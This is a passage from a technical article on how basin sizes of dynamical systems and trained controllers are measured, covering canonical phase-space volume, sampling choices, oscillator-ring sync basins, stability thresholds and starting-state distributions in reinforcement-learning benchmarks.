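where H(q, p) is the total energy. Imagine a patch of starting states that the motion carries along. Its volume grows or shrinks at a rate given by the divergence, which is the sum, over all coordinates, of the derivative of each coordinate's rate of change with respect to that coordinate. *Hamiltonian Systems as an Example of Invariant Measure* (2025) sets out the proof that a flow preserves volume exactly when its divergence is zero. For Hamilton's equations the divergence is

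Σᵢ (∂²H/∂qᵢ∂pᵢ − ∂²H/∂pᵢ∂qᵢ) = 0,

because the order of differentiation makes no difference. The patch may stretch into a long filament, but its volume never changes. This is Liouville's theorem.

Canonical volume is also the only smooth measure, up to a constant factor, that the motion preserves for every possible energy function. *New Difficulties for the Past Hypothesis* (Gryb, 2020) proves this in a footnote. Any other smooth measure is canonical volume multiplied by some density f, and if a motion preserves both measures, f must be constant along its trajectories. Different energy functions produce motion in every direction through a given state, so f must be constant everywhere. This uniqueness depends on requiring preservation for every energy function. For one particular machine, f could be any positive function of the energy, since the energy is also constant along each trajectory.

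### The argument for sampling it uniformly

Vanpoucke and Wenmackers needed this measure because their mass on a dome can start to slide at any time T, and the equations do not determine when. Choosing a uniform distribution over T would have been no better founded than choosing a uniform distribution over 1/T or log T. They instead used a uniform distribution over position and momentum, and justified this choice with an argument that goes back to Boltzmann and an approach developed by the physicist Edwin Jaynes.

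Boltzmann explained the behaviour of gases by showing that it holds for the overwhelming majority of their microscopic states. Calling a set of states a majority requires a measure of its size. Goldstein (2001), in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, requires a measure that people could have agreed on before they considered the phenomenon. The measure should also be constant in time, since what counts as typical should not change. Goldstein concludes that canonical volume is the most natural choice for classical mechanics.

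Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, also arrived at invariance, through a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. If someone tosses a long straw at random onto a circle, how likely is the chord it cuts to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle? The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on whether the chord's distance from the centre, its end points or its midpoint is taken to be uniformly distributed. Jaynes observed that the puzzle does not specify where the circle lies, so the distribution of chords must stay the same when the circle shifts slightly. Only the distribution that gives 1/2 meets this condition. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the results of 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution.

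Applied to basins, the argument would be that a good measure of size should not depend on the choice of position coordinates or starting time, because "the size of the basin" specifies neither. Canonical volume meets both requirements for a machine moving on its own.

### The weight in practice

Most testers draw positions and velocities, not momenta. Since p = M(q)q̇, the change-of-variables rule gives

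dq dp = det M(q) dq dq̇.

A tester who draws states uniformly in position and velocity can therefore sample uniformly in canonical volume by weighting each recorded run in proportion to det M(q). Alternatively, the tester can keep each drawn state with a probability proportional to det M(q) and run the policy only from those states.

The cart-pole, a standard test problem for control policies, shows how much this matters. A cart of mass m_cart rolls along a track and carries a hinged pole, which the policy has to keep upright. Treat the pole as a weightless rod of length l with a mass m at its tip, and let θ be its angle from upright. If the cart is at x, the tip moves horizontally at ẋ + lθ̇ cos θ and vertically at −lθ̇ sin θ. The kinetic energy is then

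½(m_cart + m)ẋ² + ml cos θ ẋθ̇ + ½ml²θ̇².

The mass matrix has m_cart + m and ml² on its diagonal and ml cos θ in the other two places, so

det M = (m_cart + m)ml² − m²l² cos²θ = ml²(m_cart + m sin²θ).

The weight is smallest when the pole is vertical, because the cart can then roll while the tip stays where it is. It is largest when the pole is horizontal, because the cart can't roll without dragging the tip along, so the same range of velocities covers a larger range of momenta. From vertical to horizontal, the weight grows by 10 per cent if the pole has a tenth of the cart's mass, and doubles if the masses are equal.

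If a tester draws the angle uniformly from the whole circle and the velocities uniformly from a fixed box, 16.7 per cent of starts have the pole within 30 degrees of upright, where a policy that cannot swing the pole up might still succeed. Canonical weights reduce this share to 16.0 per cent for the light pole and 12.1 per cent for the heavy one. For a single pendulum on a fixed pivot, the weight is ml² at every angle, so uniform sampling of angle and angular velocity already matches the canonical volume.

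### Feedback destroys the invariance

A working policy cannot preserve canonical volume. In the small-tilt model of the self-balancing scooter, for example, inertia is constant, so area in tilt and tilt rate is proportional to canonical area. Suppose the policy pushes with u = 2λ²z until it reaches the motor's limit. Below the limit, the divergence is −2λ, or −6 per second, and a patch of states shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its area in one second. At the limit, the push no longer varies with the state, so the patch keeps its area. Friction also shrinks canonical volume, at the rate tr(CM⁻¹) in Chirikjian's equations for a machine with damping matrix C.

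Choosing a different measure would not restore the invariance either. In *Invariant measures as obstructions to attractors in dynamical systems*, García-Naranjo, Ortega and Ureña (2024) prove that a flow with an attractor preserves no measure that is positive almost everywhere and finite on bounded regions. Almost all of a region W around the attractor eventually enters a smaller region K inside it. If the flow preserved the measure, K would need at least as much measure as W, which is impossible because the part of W outside K has positive measure. *Unimodularity and preservation of volumes in nonholonomic mechanics* (2013) notes that a smooth invariant measure also rules out limit cycles, such as the steady gait of a walking robot.

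A memoryless policy that continuously observes only positions therefore cannot stabilize a frictionless machine. Its forces don't depend on the momenta, so the divergence of the flow stays at zero and no attractor can form. A policy can have a basin only if it breaks the invariance of canonical volume, which was the reason for using that volume.

One could still use the canonical volume of the machine with its motors off. This volume is the same for every policy that runs on the machine, and it still doesn't depend on the choice of position coordinates, because that property requires only the mass matrix. But the argument about time no longer holds, because states that are spread uniformly when a disturbance ends are no longer uniform half a second later, once the policy has begun to pull them together.

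Another justification for the measure is weaker. *Measure and Probability in Cosmology* (2012) holds that "nothing can be derived from ignorance" and justifies the uniform measure by how systems spend their time. A suitably ergodic system, one that explores all states with its energy, spends time in each region in proportion to the region's volume. Goldstein rejects this justification even for gases, because they would take far longer than the age of the universe to explore their states. Under a successful policy, the machine spends nearly all its time at the target, so weighting states by time would put nearly all the weight there.

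### An infinite total needs a cap

Momenta have no upper limit, so the total canonical volume is infinite, and a share of it is undefined until someone bounds the region. Gryb notes that such bounds generally introduce ambiguities with physical consequences. The scooter's recovery probability ranged from 0.10 to 0.75 across the three boxes, even though all three were uniform in canonical volume.

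The shape of the cap matters as well as its size. The shares below are for a cart-pole with equal masses, a fixed stretch of track and all angles allowed. Every row uses a distribution that is uniform in canonical volume.

| What the tester caps | Starts within 30° of upright |
|---|---|
| Each momentum, at a fixed value | 16.7% |
| Each velocity, at a fixed value | 12.1% |
| Total energy, at mgl above a pole at rest upright | 7.5% |
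| Total energy, at a very high value | 14.3% |

A low energy cap favours states where the pole hangs down, because their potential energy is lower and more of the allowed energy is left for motion. Raising the cap far enough makes this effect negligible, but the three kinds of cap still weight angles differently. The volume at a given angle is proportional to det M under a velocity cap and to the square root of det M under a high energy cap, while under a momentum cap it is the same at every angle.

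An energy cap doesn't always make the volume finite, even though it looks like the most physical choice. On an endless track, the cart could be anywhere at the same energy, so the tester must also choose a length of track. *Measure and Probability in Cosmology* notes that for particles that attract one another and can come arbitrarily close, even the set of states with a single fixed energy has infinite measure.

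### Disturbances, units and worlds without momenta

Real disturbances need not follow canonical volume. A sudden shove changes a robot's momenta but barely moves its joints, whereas a uniform draw scatters the joints over their whole range. Vanpoucke and Wenmackers call their uniform distribution a "defeasible choice", to be revised if one knows how the mass came to be on the dome. Jaynes acknowledged that a precise enough machine could toss straws in any distribution. His prediction held only for a tosser whose aim was poor compared with the size of the circle. A robot knocked off its target is usually still near it, so its disturbances usually don't meet the analogous condition.

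Physics does supply a distribution for thermal noise, but even that distribution isn't uniform. Chirikjian shows that when damping and random forcing are in the right proportion, the machine settles into the Boltzmann distribution, whose density over positions and momenta falls exponentially with energy.

Each position-momentum pair contributes a factor in joule-seconds to the volume, so a pendulum's basin is measured in joule-seconds and a cart-pole's in joule-seconds squared, and the two can't be compared. Machines with the same number of joints have volumes in the same units, but those volumes also depend on mass. Doubling every mass in a seven-joint arm multiplies the canonical volume of a given set of positions and velocities by 128, although the arm recovers from no more of them than before.

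Many policies play games or move through grid worlds, which have no momenta. Counting states can replace measuring volume there, but the count depends on which variables the state includes. Suppose a policy reaches its goal from all 60 cells of one room and from none of the 40 cells of another, so it succeeds from 60 per cent of states. If the software also records whether a lamp in the second room is on, but only while the agent is there, the second room has 80 states and the figure drops to 43 per cent.

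Jaynes's method does justify equal weights in a card game, because the problem doesn't state the initial order of the pack and the answer should be the same for all 52! orders. The cells of a grid world lack this symmetry because walls and goals distinguish them. Jaynes also left a simpler puzzle unsolved. Suppose a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is. Jaynes suspected that such problems leave so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the invariances.

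### Canonical volume as a convention

A defender can accept most of this and reply that a measure of size need not predict anything, just as a metre rule doesn't predict how tall people are. *Probability as typicality* takes this view of phase-space volume, using it to compare the sizes of sets of starting states without implying that anything in the system is random. For the quantum counterpart, *Grand-Canonical Typicality* (2026) similarly denies that a uniform measure is a guess made from ignorance.

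Canonical volume has merits as a convention. For a given machine and a stated cap, it prevents an engineer from choosing position coordinates that make a policy look better, and anyone with the mass matrix can compute it. But the physicists who defend it use it for a much less demanding purpose than measuring a basin. Goldstein writes that a measure of typicality only has to establish when a set of exceptions is small enough to ignore, and that the difference between 1/2 and 3/4 has no meaning for such a measure. Vanpoucke and Wenmackers also used it for less demanding results. They found that the mass starts to slide at once with probability one, and that a symmetric normal distribution gives the same answer as a uniform one.

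*Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) requires a typical set also to have very high probability under every initial distribution of interest, and allows that several measures may serve equally well. This standard suits very reliable policies. If a policy fails from a millionth of the canonical volume of some region, any distribution on the region whose density is nowhere more than ten times the uniform density gives a failure rate of at most one in 100,000. If it fails from 40 per cent of the volume, distributions within the same limit can give any failure rate from zero to 100 per cent.

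## Simulations of known systems sampled in different ways

Canonical volume contains no information about which disturbances to expect, so a tester still has to choose a distribution of starting states. In simulations of systems with known equations, a researcher can measure how much this choice matters by keeping the basin fixed and varying only the sampling.

### Networks of chaotic oscillators

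Menck and colleagues measured basin stability in networks of 100 chaotic Rössler oscillators, each with variables x, y and z. The target was the synchronous state, in which all 100 oscillators follow the same trajectory, and runs that missed it diverged to infinity. They arranged the oscillators in a ring, connected each to its eight nearest neighbours, and then redirected each link at random with probability p. As p rose, average basin stability fell exponentially, so the more regular networks were more stable. The order was reversed under a measure based only on small deviations.

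The main results used starting states with each oscillator's x and y drawn from −15 to 15 and its z from −5 to 35. Drawing all three variables from −8 to 8 instead gave qualitatively the same trend. This check is stronger than it may seem, because the two tests had practically no starting states in common. A state from the second region lies in the first only if all 100 values of z exceed −5, which has a probability of about one in a billion.

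A trend can hold across sampling distributions even when the individual values change. For example, doubling the power of the self-balancing scooter's motor raises its recovery probability from 0.75 to 1 when tilt rates stay within 0.6 radians per second, and from 0.10 to 0.20 when they range up to 6. The stronger motor recovers more often in both tests, but both motors recover much less often over the wider range. The Rössler experiment likewise supports the claim that regular networks have larger basins, but not any particular value of their basin stability.

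The number of oscillators disturbed at once can matter even more than the region. *Network-induced multistability* (2018) measured the synchronous state of a model power grid by giving every node a random phase and frequency, and found a basin stability indistinguishable from zero. Each node has some chance of falling out of step, so the chance that none does shrinks exponentially with the number of nodes. If each of 100 nodes independently stayed in step 95 per cent of the time, all of them would do so only 0.6 per cent of the time. The paper's preferred method, which it describes as more robust and more realistic, is to disturb one randomly chosen node at a time over a frequency range fifteen times as wide.

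That preference depends on a judgement about which disturbances occur in real grids. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) leaves the same judgement to the user, who can choose either a region wide enough to include states that lead to every possible long-run behaviour or a narrower one that contains only the states the system can reach in practice.

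### Two measurements of the same ring

In a long-running dispute about a ring of identical oscillators, two ways of sampling gave incompatible results. Each oscillator has a phase θᵢ, which is an angle on a circle, and its two neighbours pull it towards their own phases:

θ̇ᵢ = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ).

The ring can settle into full synchrony or into a twisted state, in which each oscillator's phase leads the previous one's by the same angle and the phases make q full turns around the ring. The integer q is the winding number, and synchrony is the case q = 0. A twisted state is stable if |q| < n/4, where n is the number of oscillators, so a ring of 83 oscillators has 41 attractors.

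In 2006 Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan drew the phases of 80 oscillators uniformly from the full circle and counted how often each twisted state emerged. Basin size fell as e^(−kq²), a bell curve in the winding number q. Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod raised two objections in *The size of the sync basin revisited* (2017). Random starts could not cover the space, because even a coarse grid for 83 oscillators, with points half a radian apart, would need about 10⁹¹ runs. The winding number of the random starting phases also follows a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.47 with the final winding number, so the measured basin sizes might partly reflect the sampling.

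They measured outwards from each attractor instead. The nearest saddle point, an unstable equilibrium on the edge of the basin, lies at a distance proportional to 1 − 4|q|/n. If the basin is roughly an n-dimensional cube whose half-width is that distance, its volume is proportional to (1 − 4|q|/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−4|q|) as n grows. To check this, they pushed the ring away from each attractor in 1,000 random directions. Except at small |q|, the typical distance at which the ring stopped returning to the attractor fell linearly with |q|.

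For 83 oscillators, the basin for q = 6 is about 160 times smaller than the one for q = 3 according to the bell curve that Delabays and colleagues fitted to random starts, but nearly five million times smaller according to the cube formula.

*Basins with Tentacles* (Zhang and Strogatz, 2021) repeated both measurements on a ring of 83 oscillators. With random starts, the estimates for |q| below 7 settled within a million runs and followed the bell curve. The sampling error doesn't depend on the dimension, so the objection about coverage fails. But even ten million runs never reached a twisted state with |q| above 8, so they gave no direct evidence about the smallest basins.

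The outward measurements were also correct, but treating the basin as a cube was not. Zhang and Strogatz expressed distance as the root-mean-square phase difference per oscillator. They compared the distance at which a growing push first moved the state out of a basin with the distance from the attractor to random starts inside the same basin. The two sets barely overlapped. Almost all of each basin lay about 1.8 radians from the attractor, beyond where a push first moved the state out. Two random states are also typically about 1.8 radians apart.

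Cubes built from the average escape distances would together fill at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space. This implies that the averages were at most about 1.22 radians, while the half-width of the space is π. A cube of that size would span 39 per cent of the space along each dimension, so in 83 dimensions it would fill 0.39⁸³ of the volume, or about 10⁻³⁴.

Zhang and Strogatz compare the basins to octopuses, with a compact head around the attractor and long, thin arms that hold nearly all the volume. Paths leading outwards in random directions often left a basin and re-entered it farther away. They drew each component of the perturbation uniformly between −απ and απ, and found that the probability of return stayed roughly constant beyond α = 0.8. If the basin had been a cube that ended at α = 0.8, raising α to 1 would have cut the probability by a factor of about a hundred million.

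They expect such arms in many high-dimensional systems because of a counting argument. If every basin fitted into a cube nine-tenths as wide as the state space, filling the 83-dimensional space would take at least (10/9)⁸³, or about 6,300, basins. There are only 41, so some must stretch across nearly the full range of the phases. The argument requires a bounded state space with many dimensions and few attractors, so it doesn't apply to the scooter, which has only two dimensions.

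Groisman, De Vita and colleagues (2025), in *The size of the sync basin resolved*, explain why the curve is bell-shaped. In their simulations, the winding number stops changing after a time that grows only as log n, before distant oscillators can influence one another. It is then still a sum of many nearly independent terms, so it follows a bell curve by the central limit theorem. One step of this argument is not fully rigorous.

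Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, gives a complete proof for a related ring, in which the pull between neighbours keeps growing until their phases are opposite. (The pull in the original ring weakens beyond a quarter-turn.) The winding number then never changes, so the basin of each twisted state consists of exactly the starts that already have its winding number. With uniform phases, the basin probability is

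μ(B_q) ≈ √(6/(πn)) e^(−6q²/n),

for |q| up to the order of √n, which covers almost all of the volume. This also answers the second objection of Delabays and colleagues. In Groisman's ring the initial and final winding numbers are perfectly correlated, and the count of random starts still measures the basins correctly. The correlation is a fact about where the basins lie.

Groisman notes that the formula depends on the conserved winding number and the uniform measure, not on the exact form of the pull. A different perturbation distribution would give a different formula. In the original ring, if all the phases start within the same quarter-turn, the winding number stays zero and the ring always synchronizes. If the phases are drawn from the whole circle, the ring synchronizes in about 24 per cent of runs, according to the bell curve fitted by Delabays and colleagues.

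In a system like the ring, an engineer who tests a policy with small pushes would see it recover every time, while one who tests it from random starts would see it fail three times out of four. If the first engineer used the size of push at which recovery stops to estimate the success rate from random starts, the estimate would be near 10⁻³⁴ instead of one in four. The second engineer could infer almost nothing about small pushes from the success rate, because hardly any random start lies close to the target.

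### Distance to the edge

Random pushes can also miss the direction in which the basin's edge is nearest. In Groisman's ring of 10,000 oscillators, a random push leaves the basin of the synchronous state at a Euclidean distance of roughly 50, but the nearest edge is only 2.2 away. The shortest way out is to move two neighbouring phases in opposite directions and leave the others unchanged, which a random push almost never does.

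Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, search directly for the point on the basin's edge nearest the attractor. Their stability threshold is the same quantity as the distance to threshold. The algorithm moves away from the attractor until it leaves the basin, then locates the edge by repeated halving. It approximates the edge there by a flat plane, steps towards the point of that plane closest to the attractor, and repeats until it can get no closer. The method requires a smooth edge, and the search may stop at a point that is only locally closest. Running more searches from random points makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

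Klinshov and colleagues compared the threshold, the size of the smallest push that can cause failure, with basin stability on a pendulum under a constant force P. The nearest edge of the basin lies in the direction of a positive push (one in the direction of the force) when P is below about 0.15, and in the negative direction when P is above it. Basin stability, computed with angular velocities of up to 3 in either direction, is lower for positive pushes at every P. They conclude that basin stability fails to detect which pushes are more dangerous. But which direction is more dangerous depends on how large the pushes usually are. When P is above about 0.15, the smallest push that can cause failure is negative, while a push of random size up to 3 is more likely to cause failure if it is positive.

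In high dimensions, random testing is a very poor way to find the threshold. Suppose that every push has size q, slightly more than the threshold σ, and a random direction. Failures then come from a small cap where the sphere of pushed states pokes through the edge of the basin. The cap's width grows as √(q − σ) and the sphere's surface has N − 1 dimensions, so the failure rate grows as

(q − σ)^((N−1)/2).

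Halving the excess over the threshold reduces the failure rate by about 30 per cent when N = 2 and by a factor of nearly 10¹⁵ when N = 100. The system could still recover from random pushes well above the threshold, although, as Klinshov and colleagues point out, a well-designed push of the same size would cause failure.

Alvares and Banerjee (2023), in *A Probabilistic Distance-Based Stability Quantifier for Complex Dynamical Systems*, propose a compromise called the basin stability bound. It is the smallest distance d at which the share of states within d of the attractor that return to it falls below a tolerance. They set the tolerance at 95 per cent and estimated each share from 300 runs. A tolerance of 100 per cent would give the stability threshold, but no finite sample can establish that every state returns. The bound also works for basins with jagged edges, and it doesn't depend on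 the sampling region as long as the region is large enough.

The paper's first example is the rainforest model. With the paper's settings, the forested state has a cover of 0.5, and the forest recovers from any cover above the critical threshold. The table gives the exact values for three thresholds.

| Critical forest cover | Basin stability, cover uniform from 0 to 1 | Basin stability, cover uniform from 0 to 0.5 | Basin stability bound |
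|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The forested state disappears when the critical cover reaches 0.5. Alvares and Banerjee sampled cover from 0 to 1, so basin stability was still about one half just before the disappearance, while their bound had declined smoothly to zero. They count this as a weakness of basin stability, but the middle column shows that it comes from the sampling distribution. Near that point, half of the sampled states have more forest than the forested state itself, and the forest always recovers from those. If they had sampled only losses of forest, basin stability would also have declined to zero.

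The second example is a ship rolling in high winds, whose set of safe states shrinks as the wave strength F grows. Earlier research found that the ship's stability is compromised at F ≈ 0.07. The bound drops sharply around this value because the ship's steady rolling motion moves close to the edge of its basin. Basin stability, measured over a fixed box, does not drop sharply there.

Alvares and Banerjee generated 200 random power grids of 40 nodes each and disturbed one node at a time. Basin stability and the bound both gave low scores to nodes in the interior of dead-end branches. Only the bound also gave low scores to the nodes at the ends of those branches, which made up more than 20 per cent of all nodes. The basin stability test sampled frequency deviations up to 100, whereas most of the bounds were below 15. Averaging over such large disturbances can easily hide a weakness to moderate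 ones.

Using the bound requires choosing a metric instead of a region. Alvares and Banerjee give every coordinate a weight of one in its own unit, so one radian counts as much as one radian per unit of time, and changing the units would change the distances. This is reasonable for the ship, because the equation already scales time so that a small free roll has equal peaks in angle and rate. The grid model has no such scaling. A node's phase can be at most π away from its normal value, so a bound of 10 or 15 reflects frequency almost entirely.

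In high dimensions, a bounded test also needs a different distribution, because uniform sampling rarely produces moderate disturbances. Half the states drawn uniformly from a 40-dimensional ball fall in the outermost 1.7 per cent of its radius. For a network of 40 oscillators, Alvares and Banerjee therefore drew the distance from the attractor uniformly from 0 to 500. This choice can greatly change the measured size. A ball-shaped basin of radius 100 around the attractor would have a basin probability of 0.2 under their distribution, but about 10⁻²⁸ under a uniform distribution over the ball of radius 500.

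A tester can avoid part of this problem by reporting a curve instead of a single number. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) classifies basins using P(ξ), the share of a ball of radius ξ around the attractor that lies in the basin. P(ξ) eventually falls as ξ⁻ⁿ for a basin of finite size in n dimensions, but only as 1/ξ for the scooter's endless strip. The curve therefore distinguishes a basin that ends from one that continues in some direction, although it still depends on the metric.

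### Slices and full volumes

Researchers often map a basin on a two-dimensional slice of the state space, holding the other coordinates fixed. Marti and Leonel (2026) warn in *Multistability in the Duffing-Holmes oscillator* that a basin's area on a slice need not represent its volume in the full state space. Their system is a particle in a landscape with two valleys, or wells, under periodic shaking. A starting state has three coordinates: the particle's position, its velocity, and the phase of the shaking.

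To measure volumes, they took positions within ±10, velocities within ±2 and all phases, divided this window into 4,096 equal cells, and drew one start from each cell. They repeated this for 1,001 shaking amplitudes and 791 frequencies. A symmetry of the equations pairs the starts, so they needed to simulate only 2,048 per setting. The standard error was at most 0.011. They also mapped slices at phase zero for 16 settings, and the table compares the two measurements for three of these settings. An antiperiodic orbit is a regular swing between the wells that repeats with its sign reversed after half a period.

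| Shaking amplitude and frequency | Long-run behaviour | Share of the slice | Share of the full window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.515 | Antiperiodic orbit | 91% | Less than a third |
| 1 and 2.41 | Chaos across both wells | 95% | 51% |
| 0.3616 and 1.3 | Antiperiodic orbit | 43% | 12% |

Each slice used 256,000 starts, over sixty times as many as the full window, so sampling error doesn't explain the discrepancy. A slice is a different perturbation distribution, with all its probability on a single phase. At a frequency of 1.515, the antiperiodic orbit had lost most of its basin at other phases. The ship test of Alvares and Banerjee also fixed the phase of the waves, so its results apply to a ship that meets every disturbance at the same point in the wave cycle. A walking-robot test that always starts with the same foot forward would have the same limitation.

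A slice can also give a false picture of a basin's shape. On a random slice through the ring's state space, Zhang and Strogatz saw the basins as scattered fragments, although each basin is a single connected set.

The 12 per cent figure depends partly on the time limit. In that setting, more than a third of the starts in the full window had not settled when the simulation ended. Marti and Leonel report these runs as a separate category. Leaving them out would have raised each of the other shares by more than half.

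### Fractal and riddled basins

A basin's edge can also be so intricate that a simulation puts some starting states in the wrong basin. If a tester knows each starting state to within ε, the share of states whose outcome is uncertain grows as ε^α. For a smooth edge, α is 1, so making ε ten times smaller cuts that share by 90%. For a fractal edge, α can be much smaller. If α is 0.1, the same change in ε cuts the share by only about 20%.

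Schultz and colleagues tested whether fractal basin edges make estimates of basin stability unreliable. They simulated a driven pendulum whose basins are so entangled that any point on the edge of one also lies on the edges of others, and they varied the number of significant digits kept in every arithmetic operation. Some starting states went to different attractors at different precisions. But the estimated basin stabilities, from 1,000 starting states each, mostly stayed within one standard error of the estimate made at the highest precision. Errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled, so the size of a basin can still be measured when its fractal edge makes single runs hard to predict.

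Basin size is harder to estimate when the basin is riddled, meaning that every disc around a point in it, however small, contains a positive area of states that do not lead to the same attractor. Schultz and colleagues studied a map of the plane with three attractors whose basins riddle one another. Their estimates varied by up to 50 per cent when the numerical precision changed, in no consistent direction. The variation depended strongly on the region sampled. It was little more than a standard error near one attractor, where that attractor's basin fills almost all of the space, and up to 20 per cent in a region away from the attractors. Riddled basins require special structure in the equations, and Marti and Leonel could rule them out for their oscillator.

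Basins can look fractal because of numerical errors. Groisman cites work by Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani on packings of soft spheres, in which standard optimization routines assigned starting states to the wrong basins, which produced fractal-looking patterns. The basins seem to be smooth when calculated accurately.

Schultz and colleagues suggest checking for rounding effects by repeating the estimate at a lower numerical precision, for example single instead of double. If the two estimates differ by less than the standard error from sampling, rounding has no significant effect. If they differ by more, extra runs will not help, because the simulation is sending some initial states to the wrong attractor.

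## Basin sizes reported for trained controllers

The success rate published with a trained controller is usually the probability that a starting state drawn from the benchmark's distribution lies in the controller's basin. When a simulator gives access to the full state, a tester can start the controller from any state and measure its basin as they would for a pendulum or a ring of oscillators. The few studies that do this draw their starting states from different sources, and some report a provably safe region instead of the basin itself.

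### Starting states in standard benchmarks

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error over many simulated episodes, each starting from a state drawn from a chosen distribution. According to *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, usually draw each dimension of that state uniformly from a given range.

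The range of starting states can be very narrow. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026), which trains simulated bodies to move forward, drops each body from a fixed pose just above the floor. It adds uniform noise of at most 0.01 to the velocities and to all positions except the horizontal location, using the same limit for metres, radians and units of speed. These starting states are nearly identical, so a policy could score highly from them with a basin of almost any size.

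*Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated walker that walked well if it started upright and close to its normal gait, but fell after small pushes and could not get up. The standard task ended each episode when the walker fell, so a policy had no opportunity to learn to recover.

Some training episodes then started with the walker lying on the ground, with the rule that ended episodes removed and the reward adjusted. In the test comparing training methods, every policy started from the same positions and velocities, and the walker was pushed for half a second. Policies trained from varied starts resisted the pushes best, although training had included no pushes. The test measured distance travelled, so it ranks the policies but does not give the size of any basin. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) likewise found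 that a broader range of starting states makes learning harder but produces more robust policies.

To widen the start distribution, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* multiplied each starting state by a constant, which makes the test depend on where each coordinate has its zero. Doubling a joint angle that starts between −0.1 and 0.1 radians widens its range to between −0.2 and 0.2, but doubling one that starts between 0.9 and 1.1 radians mostly shifts the range, to between 1.8 and 2.2.

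Other tests draw their starting states from a policy's behaviour. *RAD* (2025) tested policies for two simulated robots from states in a dataset not used in training. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran a pretrained policy 100 times through a grid world, recorded which rooms it reached, and tested fine-tuned versions from ten random positions in each of those rooms. The test therefore gave small rooms the same weight as large ones and left out rooms the pretrained policy never reached. Its success rates can rank policies fine-tuned from the same pretrained policy, but a different pretrained policy would produce a different set of starting positions.

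A policy's measured success rate can depend heavily on the states it starts from. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested six robot policies on the same tasks from two kinds of starting state. Every policy succeeded in at least 85 per cent of trials from the benchmark's predefined starts. In trials that began after replayed actions had left the task in an unusual intermediate state, the best policy succeeded 64 per cent of the time.

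Uniform sampling from a box is hardly usable for contact tasks, because many random placements would put the gripper inside the object it should pick up. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) instead generate four kinds of starting state for training: the gripper somewhere in the workspace, the gripper next to the object, the gripper holding the object, and the object close to its goal. They reject states that fail a collision check or do not settle within a few simulator steps. The remaining states have no simple probability density over positions and velocities, so a success rate measured from them is comparable only with another rate measured from the same stored states.

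*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports separate success rates for three kinds of start on a task in which a robot arm inserts a rod into a hole: reaching starts, starts in which the arm already holds the rod, and starts near the goal. When training included all three, success was 96 per cent or higher from each. When training left out the starts with the rod already held, success averaged 64 per cent from the reaching starts and 81 per cent from the near-goal starts. A rate pooled over these two kinds could have fallen anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix. When training left out the near-goal starts, the policy never succeeded from either of the other two kinds.

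### Starts grown around known successes

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, set out to map a basin directly for a laboratory cart-pole, sampling the positions and velocities of both the cart and its pendulum. They trained one neural network on a detailed model of the apparatus (the lab model) and another on a simplified linear model. In training, all four coordinates started within ±0.08. For the test, they first sampled uniformly from a box with positions within ±0.2 metres, angles within ±0.2 radians and both velocities within ±10. The box has about 98,000 times the volume of the training range, mainly because each velocity range is 125 times as wide.

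A 40-second run counted as a success if the pendulum stayed within 0.05 radians of upright throughout the final second and the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre of the track for the whole run.

| Controller trained on | Tested on | Successes out of 80,979 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 26,583 | 33% |
| Linear model | Lab model | 16,318 | 20% |
| Lab model | Lab model | 46,178 | 57% |

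The two tests on the lab model can be compared because they used the same equations and the same starts. The controller trained on the lab model succeeded in 57 per cent of trials, 2.8 times as often as the linear-trained controller, which succeeded in 20 per cent. The 33 per cent comes from a different physical system, so it can't be ranked against the 57 per cent. Comparing it with the 20 per cent does show that the linear-trained controller recovers from fewer of these starts on the more faithful model.

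After 5,000 uniform draws, Xu and Tran sampled around successful starts, in neighbourhoods of growing radius, to find the basin's outer limits. States near a success are more likely than average to succeed, so this raises the success rate by an amount that depends on the radius, and none of the percentages is a box fraction. For example, the self-balancing scooter recovers when |z| is below 0.2. If a tester picks successful values of z uniformly at random and samples uniformly within ρ of each, the scooter recovers from a share 1 − ρ/0.8 of the new starts, for ρ up to 0.4. That is 88 per cent for ρ = 0.1 and 50 per cent for ρ = 0.4, regardless of the size of the original box.

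The cart's parameters suggest that the effect was large. A cart moving at 10 metres per second needs about 0.6 metres to stop under friction, motor drag and full reverse voltage combined, but the test allows it at most 0.4 metres of track. If one ignores the pendulum's pull on the cart, the same calculation implies that less than half of the box lies within the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one policy could avoid failure. Uniform sampling of the box therefore could not have produced a success rate of 57 per cent.

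A sample of 5,000 uniform starts estimates a region's share of the box with a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points, although it is small for tracing the shape of a four-dimensional region. Xu and Tran considered 5,000 starts too few for a statistically significant estimate, but the share estimated from them would have been easier to interpret than the one from 80,979 starts.

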